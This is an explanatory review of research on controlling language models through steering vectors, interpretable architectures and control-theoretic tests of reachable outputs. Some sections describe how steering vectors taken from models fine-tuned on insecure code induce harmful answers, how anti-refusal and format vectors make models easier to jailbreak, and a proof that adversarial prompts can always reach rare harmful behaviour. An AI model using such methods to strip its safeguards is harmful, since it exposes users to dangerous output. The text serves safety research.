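Developers can add a steering vector to a model without knowing exactly what the vector does inside it. Zhang and colleagues see this lack of understanding as a basic reason why it is hard to make pretrained language models write what people want. In their survey, they call these models "black boxes" that write according to hidden representations of the context.

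Much of the field's progress contradicts this claim if it means that developers have to understand a model before they can control it. Instruction tuning gave users control over tone, length and topic although nobody could explain how the networks carried out the requests, and constrained decoding guarantees a format whatever the network computes. A narrower version of the claim still has supporters, including the company Guide Labs, which argues in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* that reliable, fine-grained control requires a model designed for it.

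The claim could also mean that developers have to understand a model to know whether their control will work in cases they haven't tested. A vector that makes film reviews more cheerful might have no effect on a letter from a hospital, or might make it gloomier. Tests can reveal such failures one at a time, but ruling them out in advance would require knowing what the vector changes and how the rest of the network responds. Most of the evidence since 2024 concerns this version of the claim.

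### Reading information without being able to use it

Finding information inside a model doesn't necessarily let anyone control how the model uses it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave models 400 short patient cases, 144 of which needed urgent attention. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open instruction-tuned model, flagged only 65 of the 144. But when a simple classifier that read the model's activations was given an urgent case and a harmless one, it rated the urgent case higher 98.2% of the time.

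The researchers then tried to use this information. They subtracted the average activations of the missed urgent cases from those of the detected ones and added the resulting vector while the model wrote. At a strength of 1, the vector corrected 5 of the 79 missed cases but made the model miss 5 of the 65 it had caught. At a strength of 10, it corrected 19 but made the model miss 4 it had caught, so three quarters of the original errors remained. Turning up features from a sparse autoencoder changed no outcomes. That autoencoder was weak, however. It had learned from only about 63,000 tokens and was not very sparse, with 1,455 of its 16,384 features active on an average token.

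The 98.2% probably overstates how much Qwen inferred about the patients. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 urgent cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient messages. A classifier that detected only whether the physician wrote a case would score about 83% on the same measure.

### Superposition

Internal changes have side effects partly because of superposition, in which many concepts share the same dimensions and their directions overlap. Suppose a layer outputs only two numbers but has to represent three properties, using directions 120 degrees apart. The strength of each property is how far the activations extend along its direction.

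| Property | Direction | After adding 2 × the "formal" direction |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | (1, 0) | +2 |
| Cheerful | (−0.5, 0.87) | −1 |
| Brief | (−0.5, −0.87) | −1 |

Here the developer has found exactly the right direction for formality, but pushing in that direction also makes the text less cheerful and less brief. A different push could raise formality by 2 without changing cheerfulness, but it would lower brevity by 2 instead of 1. With three properties in two dimensions, no push changes only one of them.

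Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so two directions usually overlap much less. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared random directions with a steering vector in Qwen3-14B. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was typically within about 0.014 of zero. A push of 10 along the vector would therefore move the activations only about 0.14 along a typical random direction.

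But a push could cause a great many such small shifts. If a model had a million concepts in random directions, the square root of the sum of their squared shifts would be about 14 times the size of the push. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks can work despite the overlap because only a few concepts are active at once and later layers can filter out small values. A strong push may produce values too large for those layers to filter out. Related concepts may also overlap much more than random directions do. Nobody has a complete list of a large model's concepts and their directions, so a developer can't calculate which ones a push will disturb.

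### Vectors that work on average

Early studies of steering mostly reported averages over many prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual prompts. They made vectors for 40 behaviors, using the same method as Panickssery and colleagues, and tested them on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Every test question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behavior. The measure was the gap between the model's scores for the two answers:

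$$m = \text{score}(\text{answer with the behavior}) - \text{score}(\text{other answer})$$

They added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the slope of this line steerability. It is the amount the gap grows for each unit of strength. In an invented example, the gap for one question rises steadily from 1 to 4 over this range, so the slope is 1. The gap for another question falls steadily from 2 to 0.5, so the slope is −0.5. The average slope is 0.25, which suggests that the vector works, even though it had the opposite effect on the second question.

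Tan and colleagues found a wide range of slopes for every behavior, including negative ones. For several behaviors, the vector pushed the model's answers the wrong way on almost half of the questions. For others, the typical slope was close to zero, so the behavior could hardly be steered.

Some vectors had picked up features of the test format. The researchers had randomized whether "A" or "B" stood for the answer showing the behavior, so the training examples favored neither letter, but some vectors still worked better when the wanted answer was "A", and others when it was "B". When the answers were "Yes" and "No", it also mattered which one was wanted. For some behaviors, these format features explained much of the variation between questions in how well the vectors worked, but for most behaviors a large part remained unexplained.

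Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors with new prompts. They made the vectors with a plain prompt, then applied them when the system prompt or the user asked for more or less of the behavior. Vectors that had worked well with the plain prompt usually still worked, but less strongly on average, especially in Qwen. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback for developers, who usually want steering to produce behavior that the model doesn't already show.

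These results concern scores for multiple-choice answers, so they don't show how often a steered letter or story would go wrong. The problem also occurs in a newer model, Qwen3-14B. When Luo and colleagues steered it away from sycophancy, the gap in favor of the wanted answer grew by an average of 4.23 over 128 questions, but it shrank by 1.5 or more on at least seven of them.

### Predicting which vectors will work

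Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looks for ways to predict, from the examples used to make a steering vector, whether it is likely to fail. The thesis covers 36 of the behaviors that Tan and colleagues had found to vary in steerability, all in Llama 2 7B Chat.

Suppose a steering vector is the average of the differences within two pairs of contrasting examples. If the differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1), the vector is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If they are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the vector is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32, so the vector describes neither pair well. Braun found that steering was more reliable for behaviors whose differences agreed more closely, and when the examples with and without the behavior lay further apart along the vector.

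Wording the training prompts in seven different ways changed the directions of the resulting vectors but made little difference to their reliability. Braun concludes that, for some behaviors, a single straight direction is too simple to describe what the model represents.

In September 2026, Bhattarai and Alhanai, in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Half of each dataset served to make the vector and the other half to test it. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

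$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Here μ is the steering vector, so the numerator is the squared distance between the average activations of the two groups of examples. The denominator is the sum of the total variances within each group. If the averages are 4 apart and each group has a total variance of 8, the ratio is 16/16, or 1. If each variance is 32, the ratio is 16/64, or 0.25.

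Across all the models, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation. Within individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. It was still 0.74 after the researchers corrected for differences between datasets or between layers.

To find out why it works, they made artificial activations by adding up known directions, one of which was the target. The ratio correlated strongly with how well the extracted vector matched the target direction (0.91), but hardly at all with the maximum overlap between directions (−0.01). This suggests that a vector fails mainly when the examples don't isolate the intended concept, and that overlap alone is not the usual cause. The experiment didn't test whether overlap disturbs other concepts once someone applies the vector.

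A developer can calculate the ratio in advance and discard weak vectors. But it gives one value for a whole dataset, so it can't identify the individual prompts on which a good vector will fail. Bhattarai and Alhanai used only multiple-choice questions and didn't check whether steering harmed fluency. Their result shows that examining a model's internals can improve predictions about control, although the ratio is only a statistic and doesn't explain what the network computes.

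### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a vector that works doesn't necessarily show how the model represents the property. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many different vectors can have the same effect. A small push v changes the next-token scores o by approximately

$$\Delta o \approx \alpha J v$$

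where α is the strength and J is a table of how strongly each score responds to each number in the activations. If there is a direction v₀ that has no effect on the scores, then Jv₀ = 0 and

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the choice between "wonderful" and "awful" depended only on the first number. The vectors (2, −1), (2, 0) and (2, 50) would therefore have the same effect on that choice. Someone who had found only (2, 50) might think that positive sentiment depended mostly on the second number.

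The algebra is correct, but its assumptions are harder to satisfy than the paper suggests. The formula is exact only for very small pushes. It also requires a direction with no effect, which is not guaranteed because a model has many more token scores than activation numbers. As evidence that such directions exist, Venkatesh and Kurapath report that activations in Llama 3.1 8B varied noticeably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. They acknowledge that they did not check whether pushes in the other dimensions leave the output unchanged. The measurement also used only 200 prompts. If it took one vector from each, as their definitions suggest, the activations could not have varied in more than 200 dimensions anyway.

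J also differs from prompt to prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. The proof needs a direction that has no effect on any prompt.

The experiments support a weaker conclusion. The researchers steered two models towards five properties, such as formality and politeness, with and without an extra random vector at right angles to the steering vector. Classifiers rated the two sets of texts almost the same, with an average difference of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen2.5 3B. Researchers commonly treat differences below 0.2 as negligible.

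The extra vector did change the token scores, however. When it was as long as the steering vector, it moved them by 54% to 105% as much as steering had. The vectors were therefore interchangeable as measured by the classifiers, but they led to quite different model predictions.

Another of their comparisons may show only that the steering was weak. For sentiment in Llama, two vectors from different extraction methods pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54) yet had nearly the same measured effect. If both had been strong sentiment vectors, they should have pushed the text in opposite directions.

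Luo and colleagues found that vectors are only partly interchangeable. They replaced the real sycophancy vector with each of 320 random directions, scaled so that all had about the same effect on unrelated text. None matched the real vector's average effect of 4.23, and 95% stayed below 2.35. The researchers also built 320 vectors from the real examples after randomly swapping which answer in each pair counted as sycophantic. Four of these had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had a cosine similarity with it above 0.80.

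Both findings can be true, because adding a random direction to a good vector leaves the useful part in place, while replacing the vector removes it. In practice, a test on a few hundred prompts can't separate the useful part from whatever else the vector contains, which may have no effect on those prompts and an unwanted effect on others.

### Internal states that no prompt produces

Steering can also put a model into states that it would never reach by reading text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, start from the fact that a model can accept only a finite number of prompts, because its vocabulary and its maximum input length are both limited. Those prompts produce a finite number of activation vectors, scattered through a continuous space. To match the state that some other prompt produces, a steered vector would have to land exactly on one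 of these points. Mishra and colleagues prove that the probability of this is zero:

$$P(\tilde{r}_i = r'_k) = 0$$

Here r̃ᵢ is the steered activation at token i of one prompt, and r′ₖ is the ordinary activation at token k of another. The result holds for random steering vectors as well as the usual kind, which is the difference between two averages. Someone could design a vector to force a match at one token, but the two sequences would almost surely differ at the next.

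The proof assumes that the functions inside the network are smooth and that the weights start at random and go through a finite amount of ordinary training, which is realistic for many models. It also assumes that activations have unlimited precision, but computers round them, so exact matches are possible in principle. Mishra and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't cover models with coarsely rounded numbers, though they tested one such model and still found no match.

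A more important limit is that the theorem covers only exact matches. A random change of one part in a trillion to the model's internal state would also produce a state that no prompt can produce, but nobody would notice a difference in the text. The theorem doesn't measure how unusual a steered state is, and the researchers leave near-matches to later work.

Their experiments give a rough idea of how far steered activations are from natural ones. In three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, they tried to recover a prompt from its activations by testing every possible token at each position. This always worked when the model was unsteered and always failed at the first token when it was steered. When they instead chose the token whose activations were closest at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, which produced ordinary, unsteered behavior. The steered states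 were thus well away from any natural state, but closer to those of the original prompt than to those of other prompts. The search considered only prompts of the same length.

With 32 or more example conversations in front of the prompt, a Llama model began to behave much as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. Similar text can therefore come from quite different internal states. This means the paper goes too far when it claims that no real prompt can bring out steered behavior. It proves only that no prompt exactly reproduces the steered internal state. Developers still have a reason to test each steered version of a model separately, since prompting the ordinary version never puts it into exactly those states.

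### Narrow changes with broad effects

The most worrying side effects occur when a narrow change alters a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code. The resulting models also gave harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. Later studies produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports.

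Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether steering can do the same. They fine-tuned a model on the insecure code, ran it and the original on the same programming requests, and averaged the difference between their activations. Then they added three times this average difference to the original model's activations. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests from the StrongREJECT safety test that received a coherent harmful answer, as judged by another language model.

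| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

Steering had a larger effect than fine-tuning in all six models, which is less surprising given that steering tripled the difference. More surprisingly, fine-tuning slightly lowered the rate of harmful answers from Gemma and Llama on this test, but the vectors taken from those fine-tuned models raised it. Testing the fine-tuned models would not have revealed what their vectors would do.

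The effect of strength was also hard to predict. In a separate series with Qwen3.5 27B, the rate was 0.3% at a strength of 1, 37.4% at 2.5, 12.8% at 3 and zero at 5. At a strength of 5, only 4 of the 313 answers were coherent enough to count, so the zero doesn't mean that the model had become safe again.

Cao and colleagues provide limited evidence for emergent misalignment in the original sense. They describe follow-up work by Betley's group in which fine-tuned models could still refuse harmful requests while answering open-ended questions badly. Cao and colleagues' two main tests consist of harmful requests, so their results may mostly show that steering weakened refusal. The vectors also came from models trained on unsafe examples, and vectors from training on secure code had no comparable effect, so the findings don't imply that a vector for a cheerful tone is dangerous.

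Changes made for harmless purposes can also have such effects. Cao and colleagues cite work by Chen Xiong's group on vectors meant to make models refuse fewer innocent requests or follow format instructions, such as writing JSON. These vectors made the models easier to jailbreak. A developer who checked only the format of the output would have missed this.

### Models built to be readable

Some researchers try to avoid these problems by designing models whose internal parts have known meanings from the start. Backpack models, which John Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, give every word several fixed "sense vectors". The output at each position is a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words so far, and people can inspect how each vector contributes to the next-word scores. Hewitt and colleagues edited these vectors to steer text towards a topic and to reduce gender bias. Their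 model needed 170 million parameters to predict text as well as an ordinary transformer with 124 million. A transformer still computes the weights in the sum, so it is easier to see what each sense vector contributes than why it received its weight.

Concept bottleneck models go further by giving the parts human-chosen names. The network first estimates how strongly each concept on a list applies, then predicts from those estimates. In principle, changing a concept's value changes the prediction in a known way. But no fixed list covers everything that text can be about, so a language model also needs a channel for unnamed information, and the named concepts explain less of its output as it relies more on that channel.

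Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a model of this kind with about eight billion parameters. As Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company first built a system that labeled over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts. Steerling learned to predict these labels while learning to write. It is a diffusion model that fills in blocks of 64 tokens. Just before it scores the possible tokens, it represents each position as a sum:

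$$\bar{h} = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{score}(y) = \bar{h} \cdot W_y$$

Each kᵢ is the activity of a named concept, and Kᵢ is that concept's direction. The second sum has the same form but covers concepts the model learned by itself, and ε is the remainder. W_y is the output vector for token y. Because the score is linear, it is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts. In an invented example, a score of 5.0 for "goal" might consist of 3.2 from a concept called "football", 1.5 from unnamed concepts and 0.3 from the remainder.

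On average, named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 87.6% of the contributions to the scores. That figure doesn't separate the two kinds, so it doesn't show how much of the output the named concepts explain. The sum also describes only the last step, after an ordinary stack of transformer layers has determined which concepts are active.

Steering adds a concept's direction to Steerling's activations in several layers before that last step. Later layers then process the change, so the full effect can't be predicted from the exact sum. Suppressing a concept had side effects even in the final scores. Subtracting a concept for academic and commercial publishing raised the scores of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints", because their directions were opposite to the concept's. Madsen and colleagues therefore lower the scores only of words that the concept supports.

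Steerling was also trained to respond to steering. In an experiment that isolated the effect of this training, the score for expressing the requested concept rose from 1.208 to 1.244 and the score for text quality rose from 0.989 to 1.139, while general ability stayed about the same. These figures compare versions of Steerling, so they don't show whether it is easier to control than a prompted model.

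The loss in performance from the concept layer is difficult to isolate. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B, 60.0% for Llama 3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B, but those models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute and differed in data and design. Madsen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept layer on the same data. They conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale.

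These estimates are very uncertain. For diffusion models, prediction loss (lower is better) was estimated to approach 1.94 with the concept layer and 2.66 without it as compute grows without limit. The 90% intervals overlap, running from 0.14 to 2.47 with the layer and from 1.95 to 2.84 without it. The smallest models also distort the trend, because the concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, compared with 4% in Steerling.

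Basu and colleagues included Steerling in their medical test, where it detected 51 of the 144 urgent cases. For each case, they changed the activity of the 20 concepts most closely associated with that kind of emergency. On the physician-written cases, the best setting for these concepts corrected 17 of 85 missed emergencies but made the model miss 25 of the 47 it had caught. Changing random concepts corrected 26 and caused 29 new misses. The difference between chosen and random concepts was not statistically significant, so the concepts' names gave no measurable advantage.

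The best setting also turned off the emergency concepts, although one would expect turning them on to help. Either the names were poor descriptions of what the concepts do, or almost any change of this size disrupted the answers.

The test may have been hard for Steerling. Guide Labs first released it as a base model without instruction tuning, and Basu and colleagues used keywords in its free-text answers to decide whether it had recognized an emergency. They also set the concepts' values directly instead of using the method that Madsen and colleagues describe, which adds directions in earlier layers. Correcting a medical judgment is a different task from changing a text's style, so the result leaves open how well Steerling's concepts control tone or topic.

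## Formal tests of which outputs a user can obtain

Engineers have often controlled machines that they couldn't fully analyse. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) gives the examples of jet engines and chemical reactors, which became dependable because engineers measured and corrected a few important quantities while the machine ran. Control theory, the mathematics behind this practice, also covers what a system can be made to do at all, which is taken for granted in most work on controllable text. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes rapid growth since 2023 in research that connects the two fields, but finds no unified framework.

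An output value is reachable from a given starting text if some input makes the model produce it. It is controllable if the same is true from every starting text. A model is calibrated if its output matches the request. In symbols, the reachable set R and the controllable set C are

$$R(x_0) = \{\,y : \text{some input gives } y \text{ from } x_0\,\}, \qquad C = \bigcap_{x_0} R(x_0)$$

where x₀ is the starting text and y is a measured property of the output, such as its formality. This invented table shows how formal a model's reply is after two different openings.

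| Opening | User asks for low | User asks for medium | User asks for high |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hey" | low | low | medium |
| "Dear Sir" | medium | high | high |

Low formality is reachable only after "hey", and high formality only after "Dear Sir". Medium formality is reachable after both, so it is the only controllable value. But the model is badly calibrated, because asking for medium formality never produces it.

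### Searching for the right prompt

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, treated the prompt as the control input. They took a fragment of Wikipedia text, chose a target token, and searched for a prefix of up to ten tokens that would make the target the model's most probable next token after the fragment. For the longer prefixes, they used a gradient-based search that other researchers had developed for jailbreaks.

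With 5,000 fragments, the search could produce the actual next token over 97% of the time in each of three models. It could produce the model's 75 most probable tokens at least 85% of the time. For targets drawn evenly from the whole probability ranking, the search succeeded only 46% of the time in Falcon 7B. When it did succeed, however, improbable tokens did not need longer prompts than probable ones. A prompt of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least probable tokens the most probable.

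These figures are minimums, since a better search might find prompts that this one missed. The search could also use meaningless strings that no ordinary user would think of. The experiments covered single tokens in models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, so they don't show that a user can control broader properties, such as the tone of a letter.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit in the other direction, for a single attention layer. Part of the layer's output comes from the fixed text, and some of that part may point away from the target. If Y⊥ is this misdirected part and c is the most that one prompt token can cancel, no prompt of k tokens can reach the target when

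$$\lVert Y_\perp \rVert > k\,c$$

For example, if the misdirected part has length 3 and c is 0.5, prompts of five tokens or fewer must fail, while longer ones may or may not work. A whole model has many such layers with other processing in between, so the theorem doesn't determine which words the model can produce.

### GenCtrl

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) tested what ordinary requests can achieve over whole responses and multi-turn conversations. Their method needs a supply of starting texts and inputs, and a scorer that turns each response into a number or a category. It uses no information about the network's internals, so it also works for steering vectors and image-generation models.

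Requiring exact values would make the test pointless, because a model can produce only finitely many texts of a given length, and perhaps none of them has a formality of exactly 1/3. The researchers therefore allow a tolerance and divide the range of values into N bins.

To estimate what is reachable from one start, the system draws m random inputs and notes which bins the responses fall into. If each draw has a probability p of landing in a certain bin, all m draws miss it with probability (1 − p)^m. For N such bins, the chance of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this chance below δ_R, the system needs

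$$m \ge \max\left(N,\; \frac{\log(\delta_R / N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

It needs at least N draws in any case, because each draw fills only one bin.

The system then repeats this for k random starts and keeps only the bins that came up from all of them. A bin may survive by luck. If fewer than a share 1 − α of all possible starts can reach it, the chance that all k chosen starts can is below (1 − α)^k. The second formula keeps such errors small:

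$$k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\, \delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Here ε is the amount of error that the user tolerates in the final set, and δ_C is the chance of exceeding it.

Suppose formality runs from 0 to 1 in ten bins. The user wants values that at least 90% of starts can reach (α = 0.1), ignores bins produced by fewer than one request in 20 (p = 0.05), and sets ε = 0.05, δ_R = 0.0004 and δ_C = 0.02. The first formula gives log(0.00004)/log(0.95) = 197.4, so the test needs 198 responses from each start. The second gives log(0.001)/log(0.9) = 65.6, so it needs 66 starts, for a total of 13,068 conversations. The overall confidence is (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)^k = 0.98 × 0.9996^66, or about 95%.

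The first formula is conservative. For one start and 95% confidence, it gives a sample size of 104 responses. Cheng and colleagues checked this on Gemma3-4B, using 10,000 responses to approximate the ground truth, and found that about 40 would have been enough.

The second step removes a value if even one start fails to reach it, which is stricter than the paper suggests. According to a footnote, the estimated set never leaves out a value that at least 90% of starts can reach, but this holds only for values that every start can reach. A value that 95% of starts can reach would remain in the set after 66 starts only about 3% of the time. A gap in the estimated set may therefore mean that a few unusual openings failed to reach a value, not that most users would fail.

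### Asking for a level of formality

In the main text experiment, a simulated user asked for a story with a random level of formality between 0% and 100%. A classifier measured the story's formality. If the level was wrong, the user replied that the story was too formal or too informal, gave the requested and measured figures, and asked again. The conversation could last up to five turns. Another model, Mistral 7B, had written the openings, which were unrelated to formality.

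Without examples in the prompt, none of the three models tested was fully controllable within five turns, though the controllable sets grew over the conversations. When the first request included five examples of different levels, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. One turn with examples worked better than five turns of feedback without them for Qwen and Gemma, but worse for SmolLM3.

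With examples, Qwen3-4B had a median error of 0.09 on the scale from 0 to 1. When the user asked for 25.65% formality, it first wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27%. After the correction, it wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24%. But it didn't always reach the target. When the user asked for 96.31%, it kept writing versions of "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", all scoring about 99.6%, despite repeated feedback that they were too formal. These sentences are barely stories, but the scorer measured only formality.

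Cheng and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, without examples, and found that the controllable set kept growing with size. Calibration improved mostly among the smallest models and then levelled off. Even the 14B model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, which the paper compares with 0.33 for a model that chooses levels at random. A model that always writes at 0.5, whatever the request, is a stricter baseline and would also miss by 0.25 on average. The 14B model's output did vary with the request, but on average it was no closer to the target than this baseline.

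### Numbers and lengths

Other tasks had answers that a short program could check. The table shows how much of the requested range was controllable when the prompt included five examples and the conversation lasted five turns.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | part | all | all |
| An even or an odd number | part | all | part |
| A string of 1 to 10 characters | under 80% | under 80% | 80% |
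| Average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |

When asked for an even or odd number, Qwen3-4B was right every time. SmolLM3 was also accurate on average but failed the controllability test. The models used greedy decoding, so each opening allowed only two conversations, one for "even" and one for "odd". If the model got one of them wrong after a single opening, that answer was excluded from the controllable set.

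Qwen and Gemma usually produced strings of the requested length but were much worse at matching a requested average word length. Qwen often produced stock sentences such as "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog." The average had to be within 0.1 letters of the request, and the average for a seven-word sentence can change only in steps of 1/7, so a model would have to plan both the number of words and their lengths. Results on one task did not reliably predict results on another, since Gemma was fully controllable on formality but not on even and odd numbers.

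A model can also be controllable without being calibrated. Two image generators in the study could produce the full range of colour saturation, but the saturation they produced had a correlation of less than 0.1 with the saturation requested. A user who wanted 40% saturation could eventually get it, but requesting 40% would hardly help.

### How far the results carry

The guarantee applies only to the model, formality classifier, set of openings and way of asking that were tested, so changing any of these requires a new test. It covers the classifier's score, not how formal the text seems to readers. Replacing greedy decoding with random sampling didn't change the overall pattern of results, but with sampling the guarantee covers only what the model may produce, not what it will produce on a given attempt.

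Results for prompts also don't carry over to steering. Mishra and colleagues proved that steering almost always produces internal states that no prompt can produce. A developer who uses both methods would have to run GenCtrl separately for each.

The number of responses needed rises quickly when a user wants to control several properties together. Two properties with ten bins each make 100 combinations, so an average combination comes up only 1% of the time, and p has to be lower too. With p = 0.005 and the other settings from the worked example, the first formula gives 2,480 responses per start, or about 164,000 in total. Cheng and colleagues suggest using fewer, broader bins, such as "safe" and "unsafe".

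GenCtrl also doesn't explain why failures happen. It can show that SmolLM3 doesn't reach some levels of formality, and the recorded conversations show which requests led to which results. But the method never examines the network itself, so it can't determine whether the model misinterprets percentages or interprets them correctly but can't produce text that matches them.

### A guarantee on the activations

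Testing can only show what a model does, whereas Amo Alonso and Pavone want to correct the model's behaviour while it runs. They argue that training alone can't make behaviour reliable, because what counts as acceptable depends on the user, the task and the setting in ways that no training set can fully cover.

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, describe such a correction. They reserve the word "control" for methods that keep a quantity within stated limits, and call the rest "steering". An ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard whether or not the text needs it. LiSeCo first trains a simple classifier, or probe, for each layer, which estimates from the activations x how toxic the text is, for instance. If the score is too high, the system adds the smallest vector that brings it down to the limit:

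$$\theta = \frac{s_{\max} - W \cdot x}{\lVert W \rVert^2}\; W$$

W holds the probe's weights, and s_max is the highest permitted value of W · x. Suppose W is (1, 1) and the activations x are (3, 1). Their score is 4, which the probe converts to a 98% chance of toxicity. If the limit is 50%, s_max is 0, so LiSeCo adds (−2, −2) to get activations of (1, −1), which have a score of 0. Activations of (−1, 0) score −1, or 27%, so LiSeCo does not change them. A similar formula enforces a lower limit.

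By construction, the probe's score always ends up within the limits, and the experiments confirmed this. But the guarantee covers the probe's score for the activations, not the text. It would cover the text only if the probe predicted the text's final score exactly for every possible state of the layer. The probes tested classified about 90% of texts correctly for toxicity and 80% for sentiment. Tightening the limits reliably produced fewer toxic or negative texts, but even the strictest setting didn't eliminate them.

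The method is also less reliable on unfamiliar text. Cheng and Amo Alonso trained probes to distinguish English from Spanish and used them to make models continue English prompts in Spanish. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that the output was Spanish, as estimated by a separate classifier.

| Prompts | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 98.7 | 91.3 | 98.8 |
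| Poems | 98.7 | 81.6 | 98.9 |
| European Parliament debates | 98.6 | 60.7 | 98.6 |
| Program code | 88.9 | 28.7 | 93.1 |

Gemma often wrote in French or Portuguese instead of Spanish. A probe trained only on English and Spanish is not trained to distinguish Spanish from related languages, so it can classify activations as Spanish even when the text is in the wrong language.

### Why rare behaviour remains reachable

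For harmful text, the developer's aim is the reverse, since no user should be able to reach it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, making such behaviour rare isn't enough. They describe a model's output as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved text:

$$P = w\,P_{-} + (1-w)\,P_{+}$$

Here P₋ is the badly behaved part and w is its share before any prompt. A prompt changes the shares by Bayes' rule. Suppose w is one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt is ten times as likely under P₋ as under P₊. After six such sentences the two parts are about equally likely, and after nine P₋ is about 1,000 times as likely as P₊. If training makes the behaviour another thousand times rarer, an attacker needs only three more sentences. The prompt length needed grows with log(1/w), so it stays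 finite however small w becomes.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to common defences. A protective system prompt increases the attack length needed roughly in proportion to the prompt's length, and the model's well-behaved replies earlier in a conversation also counteract the attack. Choosing the best of n responses adds only a term that grows with log n to the length needed. None of these defences prevents the behaviour completely, although a strict limit on prompt length could in principle.

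The main assumption is that the model divides into two parts that remain distinguishable as the text gets longer, and that the bad part stays bad whatever the prompt. Nobody can extract these parts from a real model. Wolf and colleagues used a fine-tuned model as a stand-in for the bad part. Llama 2 13B Chat changed its behaviour at roughly the prompt length they had estimated. This supports the mechanism, but it doesn't establish that every model or kind of behaviour meets the assumptions.

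GenCtrl can't rule out such attacks because it draws requests at random, while an attacker searches for the rare requests that work. With the settings above, it gives no assurance about outputs that fewer than one in 20 requests produce. Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies only to behaviour that has a nonzero probability to begin with. It therefore doesn't cover text that constrained decoding blocks, which has a probability of zero under every prompt.
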